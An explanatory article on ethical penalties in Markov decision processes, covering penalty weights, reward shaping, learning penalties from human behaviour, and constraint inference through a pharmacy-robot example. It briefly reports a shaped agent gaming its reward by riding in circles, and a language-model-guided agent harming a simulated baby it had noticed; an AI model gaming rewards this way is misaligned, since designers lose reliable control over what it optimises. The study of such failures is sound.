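# Ethical penalties in Markov decision processes, and learning from past examples which actions to penalise

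## What is an ethical penalty, and how does it change an agent's plan?

An ethical penalty is a negative reward that an artificial agent receives when it breaks a norm, which is a rule that forbids, requires or permits behaviour in given circumstances. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically, and applies to agents that choose actions by maximising a numerical reward. These can include robots that plan routes and programs that learn to play games or drive simulated cars. The reward usually measures only success at the assigned task, and an agent with only this task reward will break a norm whenever doing so earns more reward. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a robot that robs a pharmacy because it is rewarded for getting a drug and not penalised for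 the robbery. Whether adding an ethical penalty stops the robbery depends on the size of the penalty relative to the other rewards, and working this out requires a model of the robot's decisions.

### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which represents a task as a series of decisions, one per step. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, list its five parts:

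- a set of states $S$, each describing the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the number that the agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. If the past matters, the state has to include it. For example, a penalty for leaving a shop without paying can apply to a robot only if the state includes whether the robot has paid.

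A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. An agent that follows a policy collects a reward at every step, and the sum of those rewards is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Every reward counts in full when $\gamma = 1$, but when $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a third as much. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

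Two value functions help to find such a policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. For an optimal policy, the symbols are $V^*$ and $Q^*$. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by taking the action with the largest value in each state.

It can get $Q^*$ by planning or by learning. A planner has the whole model, including $T$ and $R$, and computes its policy before it acts. In reinforcement learning the agent lacks $T$. As Abel and colleagues describe it, the learner starts with the states, the actions, the discount factor and an initial state, and only sometimes with the reward function. It has to discover the rest by acting. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out one common method, Q-learning.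 The agent keeps an estimate of $Q$ for each state and action, and after every step it moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update. The difference between planning and Q-learning matters for ethics because a planner can avoid a violation it has never committed, whereas a Q-learner that starts with no prior knowledge typically learns the penalty for a violation by committing one.

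### Subtracting the penalty

The simplest ethical penalty is a fixed charge for each violation. The agent's reward becomes

$$R'(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) - \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where $v(s,a)$ is 1 if the action is a violation and 0 if it is not, and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, is a positive number. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, use this form in a benchmark where a newcomer enters a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, whose members live under a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. For the agents that they trained by reinforcement learning, they set the reward at 10 for each completed leg of the task, minus 0.1 per step, minus 5 for a collision and minus 20 for a violation. The forbidden move remains physically possible throughout. It just earns less.

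Suppose a robot has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It earns 20 on delivery and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. (Wu and Lin used the same two numbers for a simulated robot that fetches milk.) The robot can decline the errand, which returns 0. If it queues and pays, the errand takes 12 steps and returns 20 − 12 = 8. If it takes the medicine without paying, the errand takes only 4 steps and returns 20 − 4 = 16, so a robot that maximises the task reward alone will steal.

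A penalty of $\lambda$ for taking the medicine without paying reduces that plan's return to 16 − $\lambda$. The returns of the other two plans don't change.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty 5 | Penalty 8 | Penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay (12 steps) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take without paying (4 steps) | 16 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Decline the errand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot changes its plan only when the penalty exceeds 8. A penalty of 5 lowers its return but does not change its behaviour. At 8, the two plans have equal returns, and an optimal robot may follow either.

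The figure of 8 is the gap in return between the best plan that contains a violation and the best plan that does not, so it depends on the circumstances, not on how bad theft is. If the queue is longer and paying takes 15 steps, paying returns 5 and the penalty has to exceed 11. If paying takes 25 steps, it returns −5, which is worse than declining, so the penalty has to exceed 16, and a robot deterred by it comes home without the medicine.

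### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

Comparing whole plans is easy when there are three of them. Most MDPs contain far too many to list, so planners and learners work state by state, using the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Since each state's value includes the value of the states that follow it, a penalty at one step lowers the value of the steps that lead to it.

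In the robot's four-step theft, it walks to the shelf, takes the medicine, walks out and hands the medicine over. The second step carries a penalty of 12. Working backwards, we find that handing over the medicine is worth 20 − 1 = 19, walking out is worth 19 − 1 = 18, and taking the medicine is worth 18 − 1 − 12 = 5. At the shelf, the robot could instead step back to the entrance and join the queue, which is worth 8 − 1 = 7. That is its best option there, so walking to the shelf is worth 7 − 1 = 6. Joining the queue at once is worth 8, so the robot never walks to the shelf, even though walking there breaks no norm and carries no penalty.

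A penalty that produces good behaviour from the usual starting point can fail in a state that the agent reaches by accident. With a penalty of 9, a robot at the entrance still queues, because queuing returns 8 and stealing returns 7. But if the robot is already at the shelf, it steals, because taking the medicine returns 8 and going back returns 7. The penalty has to exceed 10 to prevent theft from the shelf.

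A penalty also has less effect when the violation is uncertain. If a shortcut has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a violation with a penalty of 12, its value in the Bellman equation falls by only 1.2. The shortcut is still worth taking if it saves two steps.

Ethical rewards also flow backward. Wu and Lin credit this for their robot's success in a simulated room, where it comforted more crying babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it had learned from. The robot planned a route from baby to baby, while the people had wandered at random.

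Discounting weakens delayed penalties, because a penalty $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ when the agent chooses its current action. With the discount factor of 0.99 and penalty of 20 that Li and colleagues chose, a violation 70 steps away weighs about 9.9. An agent that could collect 10 now would therefore come out slightly ahead, even if doing so made that violation unavoidable. In their benchmark the penalty immediately follows the forbidden move, so this distortion matters only where a seemingly harmless choice commits the agent to a violation much later.

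Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in tasks that are sure to end, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. His agent can do this because it learns separate Q-functions for the task reward and for violations. If the two are combined into one penalised reward, they share a discount factor, and lowering it to favour quick deliveries also makes late violations count for less.

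### When the agent has to learn the penalty's consequences

All these calculations assume that the agent finds the optimal policy. Li and colleagues' results give some idea of how far a learner can fall short. They counted a run as a joint success if the agent completed both parts of its task without violating a hidden norm. A planner that knew the norm achieved this in 100% of test runs. The same planner without the norm completed the task but broke the norm in every run.

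They then trained two designs of deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, separately for each of 50 norms. With no penalties in the reward, the two designs completed 100.0% and 98.3% of the task on a familiar layout, with joint success of 6.7% and 8.7%. Adding the penalties raised joint success only to 8.0% and 12.7%, and task success fell to 10.7% and 16.0%. The agents spent about 55% of their steps waiting, and in roughly a fifth of the test runs they only waited.

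Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have waited to avoid heavily penalised violations, as if the medicine robot never ran its errand. The penalised reward favoured completing the task, because a finished task earns more than standing still, however long the route. The norm-aware planner's perfect score indicates that compliant routes existed, but the learners did not find this behaviour. It is harder to tell how much of the collapse comes from the norm penalty, because the comparison also removed the collision penalty and used one training run per norm and design.

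### Why the penalty must not be a potential

Adding a term to the reward predates machine ethics. Engineers call it reward shaping and use it to speed up learning when the task reward is rare, by rewarding signs of progress. The practice is risky. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards its goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

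Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot go wrong in this way. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A rider gains potential by approaching the goal and loses it by turning away, so riding in a full circle earns no extra reward. The theorem is that the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies.

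The proof takes only a few lines. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original problem, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem, with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ in the place of $Q^*(s,a)$. Shaping has therefore lowered the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the ranking of the actions is what it was. (Without discounting, the proof needs a final state that the agent is certain to reach, and that state must have potential 0.)

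Potential-based shaping doesn't change which plan is optimal, which makes it attractive for speeding up learning but useless as an ethical penalty. Suppose a designer gives the state of holding unpaid medicine a potential of −12 and every other state a potential of 0. The robot loses 12 when it takes the medicine and gets the 12 back when it hands the medicine over. The theft still returns 16, so the robot still steals. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts from different Q-values. A penalty in this form would therefore only make the robot reluctant to steal at first, and that reluctance would fade as it learned.

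Later rewards must not cancel out an ethical penalty, because its purpose is to make the plan that is best for the task no longer the best plan overall. Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee that an added reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Without further assumptions about the MDP, any other added reward can change the optimal policy, but it doesn't always do so. The medicine robot's penalty of 5, for example, is not a potential, yet it left the optimal policy unchanged.

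A designer can add potential-based shaping to a reward that already includes penalties, and the theorem then guarantees that the shaping leaves the optimal policy for the penalised reward unchanged. Li and colleagues tried a looser version, which gave 6 points for each move towards the goal and minus 6 for each move away. This version does not have the discounted potential form, so the guarantee does not apply. Task success on the familiar layout rose from 10.7% to 39.0% for one network design and from 16.0% to 54.7% for the other. Joint success rose only from 8.0% to 8.7% for the first and fell from 12.7% to 7.3% for the second, so the agents had learned to reach their goals but not to do so within the norm.

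### Deciding what to penalise, and how heavily

The penalised reward has two ingredients that a designer must supply, the indicator $v$ and the weight $\lambda$. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, treat these as two separate problems. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into rewards. Ethical embedding combines those rewards with the task reward. Their combined reward is

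$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

where $R_0$ is the task reward, $R_N$ is negative for violations, $R_E$ is positive for praiseworthy acts and $w_E$ is the penalty weight, which they call the ethical weight. If $R_E$ is zero everywhere and $R_N$ is −1 for each violation, this is the penalised reward from above. They define $R_N$ and $R_E$ separately because an agent with a single ethical score could pile up good deeds and disregard some of its norms.

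A designer can solve either problem and still get the other wrong. Suppose the medicine robot can also push in at the front of the queue and pay, which takes 6 steps and returns 14. If the designer penalises only theft, a penalty of 12 makes the robot push in instead of stealing, and so does a penalty of 12 million. No penalty on theft alone will make the robot wait its turn, because the list of violations leaves out pushing in.

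An indicator that covers too much fails differently. If it flags every removal of medicine from the pharmacy, paid or unpaid, theft returns 16 − $\lambda$ and queuing returns 8 − $\lambda$, so theft stays 8 points ahead at any weight. The robot steals when $\lambda$ is below 16 and declines the errand when $\lambda$ is above 16, so it never buys the medicine.

The indicator can also be graded rather than yes or no. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses a logic-based planner that penalises rule violations according to their severity. When every workable plan breaks some rule, the planner can choose the least bad one. In two test domains, the graded penalties gave better plans than an earlier framework and prevented harm to humans.

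Most systems with several objectives combine them linearly, using fixed weights that the designers chose by hand, according to *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026). *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a design for self-driving cars, includes an optional penalty of −100 for deliberately using pedestrians as obstacles, which is meant to be large compared with any reward the car could earn. The medicine robot can never earn more than 20, so by the same reasoning any penalty above 20 would be enough, because every plan that includes a theft would then have a negative return, from any state and with any queue. This reasoning requires a ceiling on the task reward. Alcaraz advises against penalties altogether for that reason, since an agent with an unbounded reward may always find one large enough to justify the violation. Rodriguez-Soto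 and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for finite problems in which ethical behaviour is possible.

Researchers in machine ethics began to treat ethics as part of the reward between 2016 and 2018. Abel and colleagues argued in 2016 that reinforcement learning was general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent, and they modelled the true ethical utility as a hidden fact that the agent must infer. In the same year, Riedl and Harrison proposed teaching agents human values through stories. Wu and Lin's paper followed at the end of 2017. Changing the reward has since become the most common approach. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) complain that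 this trend has sidelined the philosophical literature that was once more central to the field.

The main difficulty is specifying the penalties. Wu and Lin point out that listing every situation in which an agent might act unethically takes a lot of work and may be impossible, and that a hand-written rule can become invalid when circumstances change. The designer of a shopping robot would have to think of lost children, wet floors and elderly customers who need help, and choose a number for each. Their proposal, ethics shaping, derives the penalties from records of what people ordinarily do.

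## Can ordinary human behaviour show which actions are unethical?

Ethics shaping assumes that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, whatever they are trying to do. If so, an action that people almost never take in a given situation is suspect, and an agent that favours it should be penalised. Likewise, if nearly everyone in a situation does something that the agent neglects, such as stopping for an injured person, the agent should be rewarded for doing it. Wu and Lin restrict the method to ethical decisions that don't depend on the agent's goal, such as avoiding animals on the road. The designer supplies a task reward and records of human behaviour, and the algorithm derives the penalties by comparing the agent's behaviour with those records.

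### Why the people should be doing something else

A more obvious use of human behaviour is to record people doing the agent's job. The agent can then copy them, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward they seem to be maximising. Wu and Lin object that such records are expensive, so they will probably come from only a few people, who may not do the job well. If a shopper doesn't know the quickest way round the supermarket, an agent that copies them will also take a longer route.

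Records of people walking through a shopping district are much easier to get. Ethics shaping uses these records only to find penalties and rewards, and the agent still learns how to do its job from the task reward.

The people's goals also have to vary. If every recorded pedestrian is hurrying to the same station, nobody turns into the side street, and doing so looks forbidden. If the records include joggers, shoppers and people with nowhere to go, somebody has probably had a reason to turn into it. When an action is missing even from these mixed records, the pedestrians' goals are less likely to explain its absence.

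### From counts to a human policy

The algorithm first counts how often people took each action in each state. If $n_a$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$, the human policy is

$$P_H(a\mid s)\;\propto\; C^{\,n_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a} n_j}$$

where ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the values to sum to 1 over the actions. The number $C$ lies between 0 and 1. Wu and Lin call it the confidence level of the human data and set it at 0.95. At that setting, every record of an action raises its probability and every record of a different action lowers it. (They also subtract the average count from each count beforehand, but this multiplies all the values in a state by the same constant, which the rescaling removes.)

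Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues designed the formula in *Policy Shaping* (2013) for feedback from a person who watches an agent and labels its actions right or wrong. In their version, $n_a$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and $C$ is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that the person is guessing if $C = 0.5$ and never errs if $C = 1$. Wu and Lin treat every recorded human action as a "right" label.

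### From the human policy to penalties

The algorithm next turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities, using the Boltzmann distribution:

$$P_Q(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\kappa}}$$

Actions with higher Q-values get higher probabilities. The temperature $\kappa$ controls how sharply, and a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the best action. The algorithm then measures how far the agent's policy is from the human policy in that state, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

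$$D(s) = \sum_a P_Q(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{P_Q(a\mid s)}{P_H(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when the agent often chooses actions with a tiny human probability. The extra reward for taking action $a$ is

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n\,D(s) & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s) > P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s) < \tau_n\\ +c_p\,D(s) & \text{if } P_Q(a\mid s) < P_H(a\mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a\mid s) > \tau_p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

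The thresholds $\tau_n$ and $\tau_p$ are needed because an agent with a job to do will differ from strolling people in many harmless ways. The agent receives a penalty only for actions whose human probability is below $\tau_n$, which Wu and Lin say should be close to zero. It receives a bonus only for actions whose human probability is above $\tau_p$, which should be high. An action with a human probability of 30% brings neither, however often the agent takes it.

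The scale factor $c_n$ acts as a penalty weight, and $c_p$ sets the strength of the bonuses. The size of the penalty also depends on the agent's current policy, and it shrinks as the agent comes to behave like the people.

### Trying the formula on small numbers

The calculations in this subsection are not Wu and Lin's. Suppose that shoppers at a junction can go left or right, and that neither choice is better than the other. When there are two actions, the formula reduces to odds:

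$$\frac{P_H(\text{left})}{P_H(\text{right})} = \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{n_{\text{left}}-n_{\text{right}}}$$

With $C = 0.95$, the fraction in brackets is 19. If 5 of 12 shoppers go left and 7 go right, the odds against left are 19² to 1, or 361 to 1.

| Went left | Went right | Observed share going left | Human probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 7 | 42% | 0.3% |
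| 50 | 52 | 49% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 70 | 42% | about 3 in 10²⁶ |

A choice that 42% of shoppers made gets a probability of about 0.3%. If $\tau_n$ is 1%, the agent receives a penalty for going left. An agent that is undecided between the two directions has a divergence of 2.25, so its penalty for each left turn is $2.25\,c_n$. The formula depends only on the difference between the counts, so it gives the same result for 5 against 7 as for 0 against 2. More data in the same proportions makes the result more extreme.

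This behaviour suits the problem Griffith and colleagues were solving. They assumed that the teacher had one best action in mind for each state, so every further label made it clearer which action that was. When their test games contained several equally good actions, they subtracted 10 points from the extra ones to keep the assumption true. Ordinary behaviour often includes several acceptable actions, and a formula designed to find a single best one will treat the others as mistakes.

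Lowering $C$ doesn't solve this. When $C$ is about 0.54, the formula gives the left turn its observed share of 42%. But with the same $C$, if all ten customers at a pharmacy queue, theft still gets a probability of 16%, far too high to trigger a penalty. Using the observed shares directly would separate the cases better, at 42% and 0%, although the designer would have to replace the zero with a small positive number to keep the divergence finite.

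With real data, the designer would also have to guess $C$. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) reports that a wrong value severely harmed learning in a small Pac-Man game with simulated teachers.

The size of the penalty also depends on how many people the records happen to include. For the medicine robot at the shelf, stealing is worth 10 more than going back to the queue. With $c_n = 1$ and no bonuses, if the records show five customers at the shelf who all went to queue, an undecided robot faces a penalty of 6.7 for theft, so stealing still looks better. With ten such customers, the penalty is 14.0, and queuing looks better.

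Even then, the penalty shrinks as the robot improves. Once the robot's probability of stealing has fallen to 1%, the penalty for a theft is only 0.24. If the robot steals while exploring, its estimate of the value of theft rises again until the penalty grows enough to offset the rise. The robot therefore tends to end up valuing stealing only slightly less than queuing.

### Three experiments with simulated people

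Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping by running SARSA with and without it in three simulations. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the next action the agent takes instead of the best one. In place of data from real people, Wu and Lin used the output of programs they had written to follow ethical rules.

In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid from one corner to the milk in the opposite corner. The grid contains 16 babies, 5 of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurts a quiet baby if it does the same. The task reward does not depend on the babies. The simulated people wandered at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and went to neighbouring crying babies, each with probability 0.95. With shaping, the robot ran into fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, on average over 1,000 runs. The detours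 did not significantly affect how fast its learning converged.

In *Driving and Avoiding*, a car travels faster than the other traffic on a five-lane road, and injured cats lie in some lanes. The car loses 20 points for a move that risks a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight, but the cats don't affect its task reward. Shaping significantly reduced the number of cats the car hit, with no significant difference in collisions or total reward.

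*Driving and Rescuing* replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in the traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding cats, because the car can avoid a cat by taking any other free lane but can reach a person only by taking that person's lane. The shaped car rescued significantly more people. It had about the same number of collisions and a slightly lower total reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the lane changes needed for the rescues.

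Wu and Lin also report that the shaped learners committed far fewer unethical acts in total during learning. Their graphs show results for the best-performing settings of the learning rate, discount factor, $c_n$ and $c_p$. To tune $c_n$ and $c_p$ for a real task, a designer would need a way to count ethical failures, which is part of the work the method was supposed to remove.

The experiments show that an agent can learn rules from the behaviour of others who don't share its goal, but they can't show whether ordinary people behave ethically, because the behaviour came from programs written to be ethical. The agent also adopts whatever priorities the records contain. In *Driving and Avoiding*, the simulated drivers put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions, an order that many real drivers would reject.

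Aimless wandering also suits the method unusually well, because a random walker has no goal that could make an innocent move rare. Even so, the formula should produce false alarms. If 100 walkers cross a square and each chooses at random between two innocent moves, there is a 92% chance that the counts will differ. The less popular move then gets a human probability of 0.3% or less. The milk room may hide this problem because it has 48,620 shortest routes. If a false penalty keeps a robot off one of them, it can usually take another, but in a narrow corridor it would have no alternative.

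### What later researchers kept

Research teams in this field rarely test each other's methods. Vishwanath and colleagues found that very few test settings appeared in more than one team's work, and that researchers generally compared their ethical agents with agents without ethics. Wu and Lin did the same, and they argued against inverse reinforcement learning without running an experiment to compare it with their own method.

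Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) came closest to a replication in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They rebuilt the milk scenario on an 8 by 8 grid with 11 babies and reused the rescue scenario. They first trained an agent on the task alone, then trained it further on rewards from a language model that rated each action from five ethical viewpoints, including duty and care. The reward also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to keep the agent close to its original task policy, whereas Wu and Lin used it to pull the agent towards human behaviour.

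For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a second agent on feedback labelled "human", though it again came from programs that obeyed ethical rules. In the milk room, the language model's feedback worked better than the programs' feedback, but a hand-written reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked best. The language model sometimes identified a sleeping baby in the way but moved onto the baby's square anyway.

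In traffic, the agent with simulated human feedback rescued about 10 people on average, with about 4 collisions. The agent with language-model feedback rescued more. The agent with a hand-written reward rescued the most, but with excessive lane changes and collisions. This supports Wu and Lin's complaint about hand-written rewards, which were easy to get right in a small room but hard to balance on a busy road, though it does not test their premise about people.

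*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) also builds on the work of Griffith and colleagues, but leaves the reward unchanged. It blends a trained agent's action probabilities with those of an ethical policy when the agent acts, so a designer can change the balance without retraining the agent.

### Rare, wrong and costly

Even with a better formula and real records, a designer would still have to justify treating rare actions as wrong. For example, a pharmacy robot may have to go behind the counter to collect an order, which shoppers never do. Records of people who are not doing the robot's job are easy to collect, but they leave out the unusual actions that the job requires, so ethics shaping may penalise the robot for doing its work.

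Common behaviour can also be wrong. If most drivers break the speed limit on some road, the algorithm will not penalise speeding there and may even reward it. Suppose 12 people pass an injured man and only 2 stop. The formula makes stopping appear extremely rare, so it treats helping, Wu and Lin's own example of a good deed, as a violation and penalises the agent for it.

Wu and Lin consider a related objection from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who warned that agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning may inherit unethical biases from their data. Wu and Lin answer that the people who supply their data don't have to be good at the task, and that most people obey a universal ethical code. The first point is fair, but the second assumes the point in dispute. To handle changing norms, they propose keeping a queue of recent records for each state. This would help the agent drop a norm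 that people have abandoned, but it wouldn't help the agent follow a norm that depends on its own earlier actions unless the state includes those actions.

Counts of how people behave don't distinguish descriptive norms from social norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri draws this distinction, which a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises. People follow a descriptive norm, such as a fashion, because they expect others to do the same. They follow a social norm, such as queuing, both for that reason and because they believe others think they ought to.

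Disapproval is better evidence of which actions are unethical than ordinary behaviour is. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines behaviour as normative when a community's customary sanctions encourage it or discourage the alternative, and notes that such behaviour need not be common. Alcaraz describes methods that find norms by frequency, and others that use sanctions to tell a society's norms from personal habits. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) proposes a model that learns what doctors tend to do separately from what they ought to do. Ethics shaping uses only states and actions, so a recorded theft counts slightly in favour of stealing even if everyone who saw it objected.

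Norms can be hard to learn from behaviour even when violations are visibly sanctioned. In the simulated communities that Li and colleagues built, a red X marks anyone who has just broken the hidden norm, and the newcomer can see everyone's moves and marks. They tested several language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test runs. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from others' behaviour or sanctions. Ethics shaping has to learn from others' behaviour alone. Its algorithm is very different from a language model, so the result doesn't test it directly, but it does suggest that such evidence is hard to use.

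People also avoid many actions because they are unpleasant, tiring or dangerous. Hardly anyone wades through a fountain to cross a square or carries a washing machine up six flights of stairs. A robot might do either easily, and a penalty would only make it less useful. Combining examples from people with different goals doesn't solve this, because people avoid getting wet wherever they are going. Knowing what they would have gained from the avoided action would help. If wading through the fountain would have saved someone ten seconds, a dislike of wet feet explains why they walked round it. If people in a hurry go the long way round a dry, level lawn, a rule against walking on the grass becomes more plausible, but this inference requires knowing where they were trying to go.

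## Can prohibitions be inferred from people doing the same task?

When the recorded people are doing the same task as the agent, the designer knows their goal and can calculate how much reward they gave up. A customer who queues for medicine instead of stealing it gives up 8 points on the medicine robot's scale, and a rule against theft would explain why. Constraint inference takes the task reward as known and searches for the prohibitions that best explain why demonstrators passed up options with higher reward. Even a single record can be strong evidence of a prohibition.

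### From rewards to prohibitions

Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which takes demonstrations, recorded as sequences of states and actions, and finds a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Rudolf Kalman posed this problem for control systems in 1964, and Ng and Russell applied it to MDPs in 2000. A common algorithm describes each step by a few features, such as distance covered or pedestrians hit, and gives each feature a weight. It computes the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrators' totals, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

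Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) mention the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Knowing the task reward narrows the search for prohibitions. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) argue that designers can often state easily what an agent should do, but find it harder to specify what it should not do along the way. In their illustration, two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the bridge with the shorter route. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there heads for that bridge. An expert takes the longer route. A learner that knows the reward can tell that the expert gave up some of it, and can conclude that the shorter route is off limits without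 knowing why.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already used this reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They sampled trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones, and inferred that each must break some unknown rule. Usually several rules could explain the demonstrations, and Scobee and Sastry provided a principled way to rank them.

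### How a prohibition makes the data more likely

Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrators are noisily rational, meaning that they favour better-paying trajectories but don't always take the best one. If actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a permitted trajectory $\xi$ is

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\xi'\ \text{permitted}} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the return. The rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0 for someone who acts at random and very large for someone who almost always finds the best trajectory. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability 0.

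Adding a constraint removes trajectories from $Z$, so the remaining ones become more probable. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of $p$ and nobody demonstrated any of them, the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations rises by a factor of $1/(1-p)^N$. If the constraint removes any demonstrated trajectory, the likelihood falls to zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing a demonstrated trajectory.

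Suppose a customer chooses among the medicine robot's three plans, treated as three trajectories with $\beta = 1$. Without a rule against theft, the probability that the customer queues and pays is $e^8/(e^0 + e^8 + e^{16})$, or about 0.03%. With the rule, it is 99.97%. Seeing one customer queue and pay is therefore about 3,000 times as likely with the rule as without it, provided that customers share the robot's reward.

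Taken literally, this criterion would ban everything that nobody did, because a bigger ban always removes more probability. Scobee and Sastry instead build up the list of constraints gradually:

1. Predict how demonstrators would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. Take each state, action or feature that never appears in the demonstrations, and add up the predicted probability of all trajectories that contain it.
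3. Select the candidate with the largest total.
4. Measure how much banning it would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories. If the reduction is no larger than a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise add the ban and return to the first step.

This procedure greedily takes the best single candidate each round, without considering combinations. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ rounds it has removed at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best set of $i$ candidates could remove, a fraction that never falls below 63%.

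### Three routes and ten couriers

The calculations in this example are not Scobee and Sastry's. Suppose that three equally rewarded routes lead to the pharmacy and that ten recorded couriers all used route A or B. If route C is allowed, each courier has a two-in-three chance of avoiding it. The chance that all ten avoid it is then $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%, so a ban on route C looks plausible.

Now suppose that route C is worth 3 units less than each of the others, with $\beta = 1$. A courier who is free to use C does so with probability $e^{-3}/(2+e^{-3})$, or 2.4%. If all ten couriers are free to use it, the chance that none does is about 78%, so the fact that nobody used C is almost no evidence that it is prohibited.

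| Return of C relative to A and B | Chance that a courier takes C if it is open | Chance that none of ten takes C | Reduction in divergence from banning C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 more | 91% | about 4 in 10¹¹ | 2.40 |
| Equal | 33% | 1.7% | 0.41 |
| 1 less | 16% | 18% | 0.17 |
| 3 less | 2.4% | 78% | 0.02 |

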